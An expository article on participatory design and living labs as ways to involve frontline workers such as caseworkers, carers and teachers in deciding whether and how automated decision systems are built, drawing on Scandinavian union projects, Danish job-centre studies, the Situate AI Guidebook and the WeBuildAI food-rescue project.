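# Participatory Design and Living Labs for Involving Frontline Workers in Automated Decision Systems

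## Background: automated decisions, frontline workers, participatory design and living labs

An automated decision system is software that uses fixed rules, machine learning or both to make a decision, or to produce a score or recommendation that shapes one. Organisations use them to sort, rank and schedule in casework, care, inspection and production. Participatory design and living labs are two traditions for giving the people who do that work a part in deciding what the software is and does. Both are older than most of the systems they now apply to. Participatory design grew out of Scandinavian trade-union projects in the 1970s, and living labs grew out of research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the late 1990s.

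Software that sorts applications for a welfare benefit is one example. A fixed rule might reject every application in which the stated income is above the legal limit. A machine-learning model, fitted to statistical patterns in past cases, might then score each remaining application for the likelihood that it contains an error. The software pays the low-scoring applications at once and sends the others to a caseworker. Public agencies already use algorithmic tools to allocate benefits, predict where crime might happen and issue traffic tickets (Saxena, Chambers and colleagues, 2025, *Emerging Practices in Participatory AI Design in Public Sector Innovation*). A system can fall under the definition without issuing the final decision, because a score that moves an application to the bottom of the pile still makes the applicant wait longer for money.

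Frontline workers do an organisation's core work directly with clients, patients, goods or machines. They include caseworkers, nurses, inspectors and machine operators.

### Deciding with the system and being managed by it

Some frontline workers use automated decision systems to make decisions about other people, as when a caseworker reads a risk score. Others are subject to the system's decisions, such as home carers whose visits and hours come from scheduling software. Using software to assign, schedule, monitor or evaluate workers is called algorithmic management. One product can put the same worker in both positions. For example, software that ranks benefit applications can also distribute them among caseworkers and log how many each closes in a day.

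The difference affects what participation has to achieve. A caseworker who uses a score knows the cases and can tell developers where the score misleads, but the applicant has the most to lose from a wrong score. A carer whose hours are set by software has her own interests at stake, and they may conflict with her employer's. Better information will not remove that conflict, so somebody has to negotiate it.

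Decades ago, Scandinavian researchers drew a related distinction between a system perspective, which treats technology as an autonomous structure that constrains what people do, and a tool perspective, which treats it as a resource that skilled workers control (Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues, *Participatory AI*, 2025). Their worry was practical. In the early 1980s, industry used production planning systems to control people as well as material (Bødker, Ehn and colleagues, *Co-operative Design*, 2000). The two distinctions are not quite the same, since a caseworker may use a score every day and have no control over it.

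### What frontline workers know

The case for involving these workers rests largely on the difference between a written procedure and the work itself. In *Office Procedure as Practical Action*, Suchman (1983) examined this difference in the accounting office of a large corporation, where she recorded staff at work in the summer of 1979. Under the seven-step procedure for paying a supplier, the purchasing office issues an order and accounting files its copy. The receiving department marks off the goods as they arrive and sends accounting a report. A clerk matches the supplier's invoice with the order and the report, then checks prices, quantities and tax. If everything agrees, payment begins, and the papers then go into the paid invoice file.

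The case Suchman followed began with an overdue invoice for items 6 and 7 of an eight-item order. The supplier reported that this payment would complete the order. But the original order was missing, and the paid file held invoices for only items 3 and 8, so six items looked unpaid. The clerk and her supervisor searched the files until the clerk noticed that the invoice for item 8 was a second page. It also listed more tax than item 8 alone could explain. The missing first page must therefore have covered items 1, 2, 4 and 5, and the company had already paid for them. The supervisor told the clerk to call the supplier, promise payment for items 6 and 7, and ask for the missing page in return.

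Once that page arrived, the file would look as if the seven steps had followed one another in order. Suchman saw assembling an orderly record from a disorderly case as the clerk's job, not as fakery. But a designer automating such an office from its manual finds the seven steps and none of the detective work, and a model trained on the completed files has the same gap in its data.

Suchman offered this single episode from one office as suggestive. Safety researchers know the pattern from other settings and call its two sides work-as-imagined and work-as-done. Hollnagel (2017) argues in *Can We Ever Imagine How Work Is Done?* that the two diverge most when one group plans the work of another. The planners are away from the workplace, their information is late and partly obsolete, and they get little feedback to correct them. According to Ashraf (2026), in *Performance Analysis Technique*,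 organisations have typically treated the resulting departures from procedure as violations, and their attention to known failures has hidden the adaptations that make ordinary operations succeed.

Workers do not always describe their own work accurately. Suchman preferred recordings to interviews because people tidy up what they did when they recount it. A caseworker asked how she decides may recite something close to the manual. Researchers are likely to learn more by watching her handle a difficult file, or by giving her a rough version of the new software to try on one. The Scandinavian projects reached much the same conclusion by trial and error.

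### The Scandinavian union projects

Participatory design is a tradition in which the people who will work with a system share in deciding what it is and does. It has its background in a joint programme for democracy in industry that the national union and employers' federations in Norway began around 1960. Bjerknes and Bratteteig (1995) report in *User Participation and Democracy* that the employers wanted rationalisation and better organisation, while the unions wanted more power for workers.

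The Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union then took a more openly political course. Its 1970 annual meeting resolved to start a project on computer technology, which ran from January 1971 until shortly before the summer of 1973. Kristen Nygaard, a mathematician and computer scientist, worked on it with Olav Terje Bergo. The project aimed to produce an action plan, written from the workers' point of view, that would strengthen their position when employers introduced computers. Bjerknes and Bratteteig list among the results textbooks, vocational training and technology agreements, the first of them at the firm Viking Askim in 1973. According to *Participatory design* (Wacnik, Daly and Verma, 2024), the project also produced proposals for shop-floor planning systems and for changes in how the shop floor organised its work.

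Two further projects followed this model. The Swedish project DEMOS, which began in 1975, assumed that computers tend to deskill workers and that the conflict between workers and employers has no final resolution. It therefore built this conflict into its proposed procedure for negotiating over new systems. The Danish project DUE (1977–80) aimed to build knowledge within the unions so that they could influence how employers used computers.

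By 1980 the researchers had found that a union could negotiate hard over a machine whose design still left little room for skilled work. The research programme for the next project, UTOPIA, quoted in Lundin's *Designing Democracy* (2011), described earlier union policy as defensive and proposed that unions develop their own technology. UTOPIA started in 1981 at the initiative of the Nordic Graphic Workers' Union, and two Swedish state bodies provided most of its money. About fifteen people took part in the project, which concerned page make-up and image processing for newspapers.

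The researchers began with formal system descriptions, which the graphic workers found too abstract to be useful. They switched to mock-ups: a cardboard laser printer, a wooden mouse and large paper drawings of screens. The workers could then lay out a page on the mock equipment and show what they needed without first having to describe their craft. Later projects rely on two methods that have much in common with these sessions. A co-design workshop is a structured session in which workers and developers define problems and make prototypes together. A demonstrator is a working prototype that lets workers try a planned system and criticise it before the organisation adopts it.

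UTOPIA had mixed results. Its specification went to a Swedish vendor, and a pilot of the image system ran in production at the newspaper *Aftonbladet*, but the vendor ran short of capital before it had a commercial product. The requirements that the project published in 1983 had more influence, because unions used them in collective bargaining. Lundin cites an observer who found in 1990 that Swedish graphic workers had kept their occupations far better than their British and American counterparts. Little of that can be credited to UTOPIA, since Nordic unions were strong anyway.

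Bjerknes and Bratteteig question who took part in the project. Newspapers also employed perforator typists, mostly women, who keyed in the journalists' text and might have used the new technology to take over some of the graphic workers' tasks. The work agreements that the project approved barely reflect the typists' interests. A project can involve workers closely and still strengthen one group at the expense of another.

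### Democracy at work and better systems

Scandinavian writers usually gave three reasons for user participation: it improves the knowledge on which designers build a system, it gives people realistic expectations and so reduces resistance to change, and it lets members of an organisation exercise their right to take part in decisions that affect their work. Bjerknes and Bratteteig call the first two reasons practical and the third political, so the two basic motives are better systems and democracy at work. *Recommending With, Not For* (2025) makes the same pairing when it describes participatory design as both a methodological approach and a political stance.

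A workshop in which workers correct a specification can serve both motives, better knowledge and democracy at work. The motives diverge when workers and management disagree. A developer who only wants better knowledge can stop listening once the specification is accurate. Democracy at work requires more, including the right to disagree with those in power and to build up the knowledge to support that disagreement.

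Over time the practical motive became more important. UTOPIA's researchers wrote in 2000 that they had become "more of designers than of politicians". People also came to use the term "participatory design" more loosely. Wacnik and colleagues reviewed 88 design articles on participatory design and found it applied to projects as different as hospital records and wheelchairs. In 65 of the articles, people were involved at several stages. In 14, the participants were employees of one company, some of whom had volunteered while others had been sent by management. A reader can therefore tell little from the term alone about how much say the workers had.

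Elmqvist and colleagues try to recover the older meaning for AI, drawing five principles from the participatory design tradition. The first is mutual learning, in which designers learn how people work while those people learn what the technology can do. The second, future alternatives, means exploring several technical courses rather than treating one as inevitable. The third, artifact ecologies, means that a new system has to fit among the tools and routines already in the workplace. The fourth, empowerment and mediation, means that designers should treat technology as an instrument of human activity and strengthen groups and communities as well as individual users. The fifth, emancipatory practices and democracy, means recognizing that design involves groups with conflicting interests and unequal power, and using a process in which the weaker groups count.

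One of their cases, which the COVID-19 lockdowns interrupted, illustrates several of these principles in a factory. Quality-assurance workers at the toy maker LEGO measure parts and look for production errors. Through field visits and workshops, the designers learned that many measuring mistakes happened because almost symmetrical parts are easy to turn the wrong way. They planned a system that would use a camera to recognise a part and its position, and then guide the measurement. They demonstrated glasses, projections and screens as ways to display the guidance. The workers rejected the glasses and favoured ordinary displays, and the designers settled on a screen built into the table top. The system also had to work with the software that supplied the drawings and the database that stored the results. A later version reduced the equipment to a single phone or tablet camera.

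Elmqvist and colleagues illustrate the principles with such cases, which they chose from projects that team members already knew. None comes from health care, finance or government services, where much automated casework takes place. The principles also apply mainly to systems that developers build on top of large general-purpose models. The team concedes that no local group of workers can realistically take part in training those models because of the capital and scale involved.

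### Living labs

Living labs have a different origin. In the late 1990s, William J. Mitchell, Kent Larson and Alex Pentland at MIT explored the idea of a laboratory for studying how people live with new technology. Early versions were controlled environments, such as a simulated home where researchers could watch people use new information technology. European projects, drawing partly on participatory design, moved the idea into places where people live and work.

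The European Network of Living Labs, a non-profit association, formed in November 2006 under the Finnish presidency of the European Union. It has accredited about 500 labs and accepts members from outside Europe. Its definition, the most widely used, describes living labs as "user-centred open innovation ecosystems" that combine research and innovation in one process, and in which users and other partners create new things together in everyday conditions. Put simply, a living lab develops and tests a technology with its users in their real setting, over repeated rounds. The network expects the partners to come from government, universities, business and civil society, and the lab to coordinate them. It also expects users to help create the technology, which distinguishes a living lab from a testbed, where users only react to a finished design.

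City districts, university campuses and services that help start-ups test products are all called living labs. The term usually refers to a standing partnership, but people also use it for a single project within one.

### The two traditions compared

| | Union-based participatory design | Living lab |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the agenda | Unions and allied researchers | The partners, often led by the firm or public body that wants the innovation |
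| Where the work happens | Factories, union courses, design laboratories | The users' everyday setting |
| How long it lasts | One funded project, roughly two to five years | A standing partnership with successive projects |
| Who owns the result | Unions keep the knowledge and agreements; a vendor owns any product | Open: the partners have to agree on it |

The contrast over the agenda is less sharp in practice than in the table. According to an account by Bauhaus Dessau, the unions approached researchers who knew about computers. But Clement, Griffiths and van den Besselaar (1992), in *Participatory Design Projects*, revisited ten early projects, including UTOPIA, and found that researchers had initiated almost all of them. The union connection still mattered because it gave workers an organisation of their own that could disagree with management. The definition of a living lab doesn't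 require such an organisation, and employees may enter simply as "users", alongside customers and citizens, while their employer is a founding partner.

Living labs have the advantage of taking place in real settings. UTOPIA's workers designed in a laboratory, and Bjerknes and Bratteteig suspect that this weakened the project's influence on actual workplaces. Problems like those Suchman recorded, such as a missing page or a tax figure that does not add up, occur in real files but seldom in prepared exercises.

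Living labs can also, in principle, last longer. Clement and colleagues found that the early participatory design projects seldom became self-sustaining in the organisations that hosted them. In Swedish projects led by the researcher Siv Friis, the prototyping equipment left the workplace when the project ended, so the users could not continue. A standing partnership could avoid that if its funding lasts.

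Ownership is the least settled of the four points. Elmqvist and colleagues describe a start-up that involved farmers in developing machine-learning weather forecasts, through workshops and a seat on its advisory board. The farmers decide where the weather stations stand in their fields and receive better forecasts, but the company owns the stations and the data. An employer could make the same arrangement with its staff, whose corrections would improve a model they do not own. Neither tradition has a standard answer on ownership, so workers have reason to raise it at the start of a project.

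### Degrees of participation

Bjerknes and Bratteteig distinguish participation, which means that users are active in the development work, from influence, which means that users have power to make design decisions. A caseworker can attend every workshop without having a say in any decision, while a staff representative with a veto can stop a system at a single meeting. Saxena and colleagues observe a similar variation in public-sector AI projects, which differ in how deeply they involve people and in how much those people affect the outcome.

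The usual measure of influence is Sherry Arnstein's 1969 ladder of citizen participation in planning, which has eight rungs, from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top. Four of the rungs cover most of what happens in workplaces. An agency that informs its caseworkers about the benefit software tells them what it will do and when it will arrive. An agency that consults them shows them a draft list of the factors in the risk score and collects their comments, but remains free to ignore those comments. In a partnership, caseworkers and developers draw up the list together and must agree on it. With delegated power, workers make some of the decisions, such as whether to approve the score, through their representatives, before it goes into use.

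Workers need more than an invitation to move up the ladder of participation. The Danish researcher Finn Kensing, whom Clement and colleagues quote, set three basic requirements: employees need access to relevant information, the possibility of taking an independent position, and some part in the decision. Employees also need time to develop an independent position. A Canadian project for university secretaries paid for temporary staff to cover their work, whereas nurses in a Norwegian hospital project remained responsible for their regular duties throughout.

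In *Co-Producing AI*, Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025) place their proposal near the top of Arnstein's ladder, with shared checkpoints and a right of veto for the communities that an AI system affects. The proposal was developed in four workshops in Montréal with twenty researchers, industry practitioners and civil-society advocates, and no workforce has tried it yet. Elmqvist and colleagues cite one analysis that applied the ladder to recent work on participatory AI and found that most of it sits lower, informing or consulting people, which is one reason such participation is criticized as token.

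Timing also limits participants' influence. Another study in their survey, based on published projects and interviews with practitioners, found that most participation comes after developers have settled the core of the system. Mushkani and colleagues likewise report that experts tend to define the problem on their own. For example, caseworkers usually see a draft risk score only after someone has decided that the agency needs one.

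## Deciding with workers what to automate

Workers have a say in whether a system is needed only if they take part from the first stage, which starts with the work and the question of what software should take over, if anything. There is no standard procedure for this stage. The sequence in the table combines methods that researchers have mostly used separately, many of them in Danish job centres and American public agencies.

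| Step | What goes in | Method | Document that comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe the work | Access to real cases, with clients' consent | Shadowing and interviews | Description of the work as staff do it |
| Map tasks and handovers | That description, plus the forms, records and software in use | Workshop with everyone who handles a case | Map of decisions, information and responsibilities |
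| Collect hard cases | Anonymised cases and workers' accounts of them | Storyboards and interviews | Casebook giving the reasons for each decision |
| Define a good decision | The casebook, the law, and the views of workers and clients | Deliberation workshop | Register of agreed and disputed criteria |
| Choose what to build | The earlier documents and an account of the available data | Deliberation guide | Charter of permitted and excluded uses, or a decision not to build |

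Before the first session, the organisation has to state what the group may decide. *Deciding how to respond* (2025), a framework for policymakers who deliberate about AI systems, puts this in a terms-of-reference document that sets out scope, timeframe, authority and limits. Authority matters most to caseworkers, who should be told at this stage if management will treat their conclusion only as advice.

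### Observing and mapping the work

Shadowing means following workers through their ordinary tasks and asking about each task as it arises. *Street-Level Algorithms and AI in Bureaucratic Decision-Making* (Flügge, Hildebrandt and Møller, 2021) combined shadowing with other methods to study Danish job placement, where caseworkers help unemployed people back to work and enforce the conditions attached to their benefits. Flügge observed six meetings between caseworkers and jobseekers and asked the caseworkers how they prepared and which data mattered most.

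The case system records each decision as the work of one caseworker, but the observations showed how much caseworkers depend on others. They read colleagues' notes from earlier meetings, doctors' reports and union papers, and leave notes for whoever sees the jobseeker next. An earlier study that Flügge and colleagues cite found this information scattered across more than 20 IT systems and organisations. A map of handovers shows who produces each item, who relies on it and what happens when it is late. Without one, developers are likely to design for one person working alone. One caseworker pointed out that software offering the advice colleagues usually give could reduce the need to consult them.

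Social workers deliberately leave some of their work out of the files. In *Discretion and Public Digitalisation*, Petersen (2021) used three years of fieldwork in two Danish municipalities to describe judgments about unemployed people that social workers would never write down. An observer who records such judgments may expose a client to the consequences the social worker was trying to prevent. Workers who foresee this will say little, so they need a chance to correct the observer's description and remove things from it before managers or developers receive it.

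### Hard cases from Danish job placement

A storyboard follows one invented person through a series of decisions, giving a group a concrete case to debate. Flügge and colleagues used a written scenario of this kind in October 2019, at a workshop they ran with the Danish Association of Social Workers for about 35 caseworkers from different public services. It described a 40-year-old with two children, a background in IT, arthritis and early signs of depression, whose status changes from ready for work to not ready. After an introduction to AI, the caseworkers discussed four decisions in groups. Each then voted on whether an algorithm could make the decision, advise on it or do neither.

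| Decision | May decide | May advise | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request medical documentation | 9 | 14 | 0 |
| Begin with a gradual start on an internship | 0 | 20 | 1 |
| Judge whether the internship is going well | 0 | 19 | 2 |
| Move the person to a less demanding internship on health grounds | 1 | 13 | 7 |

The caseworkers' reasons are more informative than the totals. Caseworkers wanted a system's advice to strengthen their case for medical documentation, which costs the job centre money and needs management's approval. They also wanted support in conversations with jobseekers. One imagined telling them that a recommendation was based on what had helped most people in the same situation, not on three cases the caseworker remembered. Another wanted help understanding difficult medical records. A third would have welcomed a reminder that someone had failed to complete nine internships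 in a row, as long as the system did not archive the comment.

The Danish labour-market agency had instead built an algorithm that predicts a newly unemployed person's risk of long-term unemployment. Caseworkers struggled to understand the prediction, and its value was unclear to them and to the jobseekers. A risk estimate describes the jobseeker's prospects, but the caseworkers wanted information they could use to negotiate with the manager about money and with the jobseeker about the next step. The advice they wanted, about which internships have suited similar people, is also a kind of prediction, but it concerns the help on offer as well as the person's chances. Advice that strengthens the caseworker's position also makes it harder for the jobseeker to refuse, and the workshop could not weigh this drawback because no jobseekers took part.

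Nine people at the workshop were willing to let an algorithm request medical documentation, which many there saw as almost a standard step. This had looked like the simplest vote, but only nine or ten of those attending had worked in a job centre, and one participant introduced the point with "I don't know the criteria for when to collect a medical record". Subsequent interviews with five job-placement specialists, four caseworkers and a manager undermined the result. One specialist described meeting a jobseeker in a psychiatric hospital shortly before discharge. In such cases, doctors may still be working on the diagnosis and the jobseeker may not know why he or she is out of work, so requesting the record is a less obvious first step than it might seem. In a later round of telephone interviews, caseworkers added that some jobseekers take the request as a sign of distrust or an act of power,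 which can damage the cooperation the rest of the case depends on.

In another case from the interviews, a woman had used cannabis for several years. Jobseekers who use cannabis or are in treatment for it must still meet requirements such as submitting two applications a week. Her caseworker registered her as on sick leave until their next meeting so that she could start treatment, and proposed a joint meeting with the rehabilitation counsellor. The caseworker expected that the woman would otherwise either not get to treatment or miss her job centre appointments and lose money as a sanction. A casebook entry would record those reasons, but the case system would give a model trained on it only the period of sick leave.

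Flügge and colleagues conclude that caseworkers, too, can oversimplify decisions when they think about them in the abstract. A vote is therefore a reasonable way to start a discussion but a poor basis for a specification. The study is also small and predates the spread of large language models. In 2019, caseworkers wished for help with difficult medical records, which general-purpose chatbots now routinely offer. Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, note that government employees increasingly use such tools, even in child-welfare cases. Better software makes a record easier to read, but the caseworker still has to judge whether she will lose the jobseeker's trust by asking for the record.

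### Writing down what a good decision is

Job placement has no obvious measure of success. Flügge and colleagues contrast it with criminal justice, where one can ask whether a person reoffended or missed a court date. It is much harder to say whether an internship worked or sick leave was right. A developer who needs a target will tend to use an outcome already in the database, such as whether the person left benefits within six months. By that measure, the sick leave for the woman with the cannabis problem could count as a failure even if she completed her treatment.

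Petersen found that social workers disapproved of predefined case outcomes altogether. They switched between processes and combined them because they were trying to change how a case would turn out, rather than find the best route to a fixed outcome. Petersen concludes that users should help decide which problem a system should solve, as well as explain how they do their work.

Workers and managers who disagree about criteria can still write them down. *The urban right to AI* (2026), a proposal for city governments that use AI in public space, includes a value register that gives each criterion a provisional definition and marks it as a benchmark or as contested. In a job centre, holding the four meetings a year that the law requires could be a benchmark, while how soon a person with depression should start an internship would be marked as contested. An argument log, which *Deciding how to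 respond* recommends, can record the reasons on each side. Together, the two documents make it harder for a developer to settle the dispute unnoticed when choosing data and weights.

### Predicting, displaying information or building nothing

The City of San Francisco's *SF AI Playbook* tells staff to confirm first that a problem needs AI, and then to choose the simplest approach that works. The options are to predict an outcome, display information or build nothing. Prediction is the most demanding, because the organisation must record the outcome reliably, workers must accept it as a proper aim, and staff must be able to do something useful with a warning. Displaying information requires less. A screen that gathers a jobseeker's past internships saves the caseworker a search through several systems and leaves the judgment to them. Building nothing is the right choice when the problem has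 a cause that the system would not fix, such as a shortage of doctors to write the reports.

If the group decides to go ahead, it can record its decision in the charter proposed in *The urban right to AI*, which lists objectives and non-objectives, and intended and disallowed uses. For the software that sorts benefit applications, faster payment might be an objective, and comparing caseworkers' speed might be a disallowed use.

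### The Situate AI Guidebook

*The Situate AI Guidebook* (Kawakami, Coston and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed aid to this choice. It addresses whether a public agency should develop or deploy a proposed tool, and under what conditions. Most earlier toolkits for responsible AI are designed for systems that someone has already decided to develop.

The team developed it between November 2022 and June 2023 with people from four US public agencies and three community advocacy groups. The 32 participants included seven agency leaders, seven developers, analysts or researchers, seven frontline decision-makers and eleven community advocates. Because the agencies gave access to few frontline staff, the team separately recruited people with relevant backgrounds, including social work students with field experience. Participants proposed questions that agencies ought to discuss before seeing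 and commenting on those of earlier participants.

The result is a set of 132 questions under four headings:

- **Goals and intended use (52 questions).** What evidence shows that the problem exists and that technology could remedy it? If the tool improved its target outcome perfectly, what problems might that create elsewhere?
- **Societal and legal considerations (38).** Can the group agree on what fairness means in this setting? Can the people affected take legal action?
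- **Data and modelling constraints (18).** Has the definition of a recorded item changed over time? Who should decide which data to leave out?
- **Organisational governance (24).** Who would ideally monitor the tool after launch, who actually will, and what risks follow from the difference?

An agency appoints a facilitator, who chooses the topics and invites the people needed to discuss each one. The group discusses a selection of the questions (the guidebook recommends 19 of the 52 on goals), while the facilitator notes disagreements and gaps in what the group knows. The facilitator then writes a report with a recommendation, the reasons for it, any follow-up tasks, and the main counter-arguments with a response to each. The agency publishes the report and invites comments, including anonymous ones.

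One developer described how agency leaders had asked for a model to find fraud in cases where nobody suspected any. The developer's team tried to talk them out of it because the model would have produced many false alarms and more referrals than investigators could handle, and because a fraud investigation is highly intrusive for the person investigated. The developer felt that leadership had proposed the model as a "cool thing we could do". Discussing what evidence there was of the problem and what would happen to the referrals could have revealed these difficulties before anyone assigned a team to the project.

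Frontline participants were less sure that they would speak freely in a room with their managers. Two suggested that frontline workers meet separately first and bring a written position to the joint session. One also wanted compulsory attendance, because busy colleagues would otherwise skip the meetings and those who came might not be representative. A weakness of the guidebook is its suggestion that sessions on data and modelling could include only AI practitioners, even though its questions on that topic include who should take part in decisions about data. Practitioners meeting alone could miss that a category in the records changed its meaning, because a caseworker may be the only person who knows.

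Kawakami and colleagues did not test whether the guidebook changes what agencies approve. They left that to future research, and the participating agencies planned to explore its use through pilots.

### Skills that look easy to automate

Good questions help little if the people answering them misunderstand the work. *AI Failure Loops in Devalued Work* (Kawakami, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) examines social work, home health care and school teaching in the United States. Women do most of this work, and its status and pay are low relative to the training it requires. The paper describes a loop in which developers overestimate what AI can do and underestimate what the workers do. The resulting tool fits the work badly, and its failure leads people to value the workers' skills even less.

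Six failures contribute to the loop. Designers misunderstand the workers' expertise, put managers' goals ahead of workers' needs, leave workers out of the design, and evaluate the tool on terms that favour it. Employers then require workers to use it, and workers take the blame when it goes wrong.

For example, developers of AI tutoring software for schools wanted every pupil to work at their own pace. But teachers had to keep the class roughly together so that pupils could discuss the same material, and some eventually abandoned the software because they could not reconcile the two. Someone who thinks of teaching as delivering exercises will not foresee this conflict, because they will not recognize keeping a class together as a task. Similarly, one child welfare tool predicted whether a child would be removed from home within two years, whereas the law required screeners to assess immediate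 danger.

Care robots illustrate the same misjudgment in home care. Governments and investors have spent heavily on them, partly to relieve the shortage of carers. A review of 27 papers, cited by Kawakami and colleagues, found mixed results at best. It also found that the robots seldom saved time, because carers had to operate and maintain them. Meanwhile, a 2022 survey found only nine studies of technology to support home health aides, and in seven of them, the aides were one of several intended user groups.

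The argument is based on a focused literature review and the team's experience in three occupations, which it chose because it had worked in them. The team did not measure how often devaluation causes a system to fail. Tools for doctors, who have high status, have also failed because developers built early versions without consulting them. The difference is that doctors then ignored the tools, which gave developers a reason to find out what doctors needed.

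### Whether public servants see themselves as designers

Workers can also underestimate their own part in design. In *Curbing Algorithmic Kafka*, a Delft doctoral thesis on how Dutch public organisations design algorithmic systems, Nouws (2026) proposes that public servants underestimate their influence on these systems as long as they do not consider themselves "socio-technical designers". The term covers people who shape the rules and working practices around software as well as the software itself. Dutch doctoral candidates submit such propositions for debate, and this one concerns public servants in general, so it does not establish how caseworkers see themselves.

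The Danish evidence suggests why the proposition could hold for them. The caseworker who wanted the reminder about failed internships insisted that he was still the specialist and the one exercising discretion, but he was describing his authority over a case, not over the system. Flügge and colleagues, citing Petersen's earlier work, point out that caseworkers also shape the system every day by deciding what to record. Nouws adds that rigid software moves discretion from frontline workers to the people who design it. A caseworker who thinks of design as somebody else's job may therefore lose some of her discretion to the designers without noticing.

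Another Delft thesis, van Krimpen's *Public Organizations in Transition* (2026), examines co-creation through the knowledge boundaries between machine-learning developers and end-users, which it treats as changing. If so, neither side has to master the other's field before the work begins. But a change in self-image will not achieve much alone. Nouws also argues that only institutional changes can transform how public organisations design. The changes Nouws proposes include a designated designer for the whole system and a specification that covers more than the technology.

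### The objection that workers defend their routines

A manager may reasonably suspect that workers will reject anything that threatens their jobs or habits. The Danish government has been working to replace discretion with objective criteria, and supporters of this change regard discretion as subjective and random. In their view, a caseworker asked about automation has a personal stake in the answer. Some workers also fear losing their jobs. One developer in the guidebook study said frontline staff might expect AI tools to displace them, although the agency had no such plan.

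The available evidence does not show workers rejecting automation on principle. In the Danish workshop, no decision drew a majority against AI, and nine of 23 voters were ready to hand one decision over to it entirely. Care workers and teachers often ask for too little for themselves. According to Kawakami, Taylor and their colleagues, participants in past design projects put their clients' needs first and neglected their own unless the designers prompted them. Managers also do harm when they automatically suspect workers of opposing automation on principle. School districts and developers have blamed teachers' incompetence for the failure of classroom software, and child-welfare workers who questioned a risk score were told why the score was right.

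A design team can respond better to workers' objections by separating claims about errors from claims about jobs. If a caseworker says that automatic requests for medical records will go wrong for people leaving psychiatric hospital, the team can check this against the casebook. If she also says that the system will eliminate two posts on her team, she is raising a conflict of interest that calls for negotiation and, in some countries, a works council's consent, but it does not make her claim about medical records false.

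Part of the objection is still valid, because people who follow established routines can treat clients badly without realizing it. That is a reason to include clients or their advocates when the group defines a good decision. The guidebook's first version does this only partly. Advocates helped write its questions, but its workshops are designed mainly for agency staff.

### When workers conclude that a system should not be built

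The guidebook's report template allows a negative recommendation, but agency leaders can note the objections and proceed anyway. The original design required the workshop to reach consensus before a project could move forward, but the team dropped this requirement after participants called it impractical and unnecessary. When the guidebook appeared in 2024, US public agencies did not have to document such early deliberations.

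How workers can respond to an automated system depends largely on how much power they have. Doctors can ignore a tool, and judges have disregarded risk scores without fear for their jobs. Social workers usually cannot refuse, and teachers who abandon a product may find that the next one is no better. Workers who cannot resist a system once it is in use have the most to gain from a formal right to reject it beforehand. They also have reason to insist that the project's report record their dissent, since managers can cite even slight involvement as proof that workers supported the project.

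Refusing to automate is especially difficult inside a project that exists to build something. Petersen worked within EcoKnow, a Danish research project on case-management systems. When the researchers presented how social workers actually used discretion, industry and municipal partners resisted the findings because they did not fit the partners' hopes for AI. Critical research and public scrutiny from outside such projects contributed to the end of a Danish child-welfare tool and to decisions by some US states to stop using similar ones.

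Many agencies buy automated systems rather than build them. Johnson and colleagues interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities between December 2023 and June 2024, and five of the cities had no capacity to develop AI themselves. Workers in those cities would need to raise objections before the city asks vendors for offers. They may not get that chance, because cities' cost thresholds let employees acquire cheap or free tools without the usual purchasing checks. An agency that wants workers' advice on what to automate would have to choose which tools to review by what they do, regardless of price.

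Those who decide not to build a tool should also record what would make them reconsider. If caseworkers turned down a tool in 2019 because software could not make sense of medical records, their reason is now out of date. But a more capable model would not resolve a concern that an automatic request would look like distrust.

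## Building workers' knowledge into data, rules and weights

An agency that decides to build a system still has to turn what its workers know into data and arithmetic. Frontline workers can influence four technical choices: what the model predicts, which recorded data it uses, which answers it learns from in past cases, and how much each of several competing aims counts. Developers can settle all four without asking anyone, because each looks like a detail of implementation. For the software that sorts benefit applications, the choices might look like this:

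| Choice | A developer's likely default | What caseworkers might ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Whether an application contains any error | Whether it contains an error that changes the payment |
| Data | Every field in the case system | Only the fields that staff fill in consistently |
| Labels for past cases | The original decision | A fresh judgement by two caseworkers who can see the result of any appeal |
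| Weights | The same cost for every mistake | A higher cost for delaying someone with no other income |

An applicant who misspells a street name is still entitled to the same amount. A model that flags every kind of error will delay that application unnecessarily.

### What a recorded field means

Many systems depend on what frontline workers write down. The hospital system CONCERN, for example, takes its inputs from nurses' records. But a worker may mean something by an entry that a developer would not guess. The Danish caseworker put the woman with the cannabis problem on sick leave to suspend a requirement, but a developer would read "sick leave" as a fact about health.

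A model that predicts long-term unemployment from this field would group people recovering from surgery with people whose caseworker had given them extra time. Some caseworkers probably use the field to give people time more often than others do, so the model would also reflect who handled the file. Caseworkers can help by sorting the entries in a sample of old files by purpose. If the notes let them tell the two uses apart, developers can split the field. Otherwise, developers may do better to drop it. A new field for the real reason would make future records clearer, but it would also record information that caseworkers had chosen to leave out.

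Labels, the answers that a model learns to reproduce for past cases, raise a similar problem. The easiest labels to obtain are the decisions that staff already made, and those decisions reflect habits that nobody would defend as policy. At 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh non-profit that passes surplus food from shops and caterers to food pantries and other organisations, 20 per cent of the recipient organisations received 70 per cent of the donations, partly because the dispatchers who matched donations by hand tended to remember organisations they had served recently. A model trained on their records would have learned to favour the same organisations.

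### WeBuildAI and the food-rescue participants

Min Kyung Lee and colleagues avoided this problem by asking people to judge invented cases. They worked with 412 Food Rescue for a year and published the resulting framework, WeBuildAI, in 2019. It aimed to let the people involved in the service decide how an algorithm should balance need against travel distance. The organisation also wanted to reduce the workload, because a dispatcher had more than 100 donations to place on a busy day.

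The 23 participants were all three staff members who oversaw the matching, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteer drivers (counting a couple who took part together as one) and six donors. Fifteen participants completed all the individual sessions. The people who eat the food did not take part, and staff of the recipient organisations spoke for them.

The researchers drew the model's inputs from earlier interviews about what makes an allocation fair. They kept the factors people mentioned most often and for which reliable data existed: travel time, the recipient's size, food access, income and poverty in its clients' neighbourhood, the time since its last donation, its total donations over three months, and the type of food. They left out addresses and types of organisation because participants might have guessed the clients' race, age or gender from them.

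In the first session, each participant thought aloud while looking at 40 to 50 randomly generated pairs of recipients and choosing which should receive a donation. In a second session, participants wrote their own scoring rule by assigning points to each factor. Thirteen of them then answered another 50 to 100 pairs, because writing the rule had changed or sharpened their views. One volunteer had sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones, and decided while writing the rule that size should not matter.

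### Fitting a model to one person's choices

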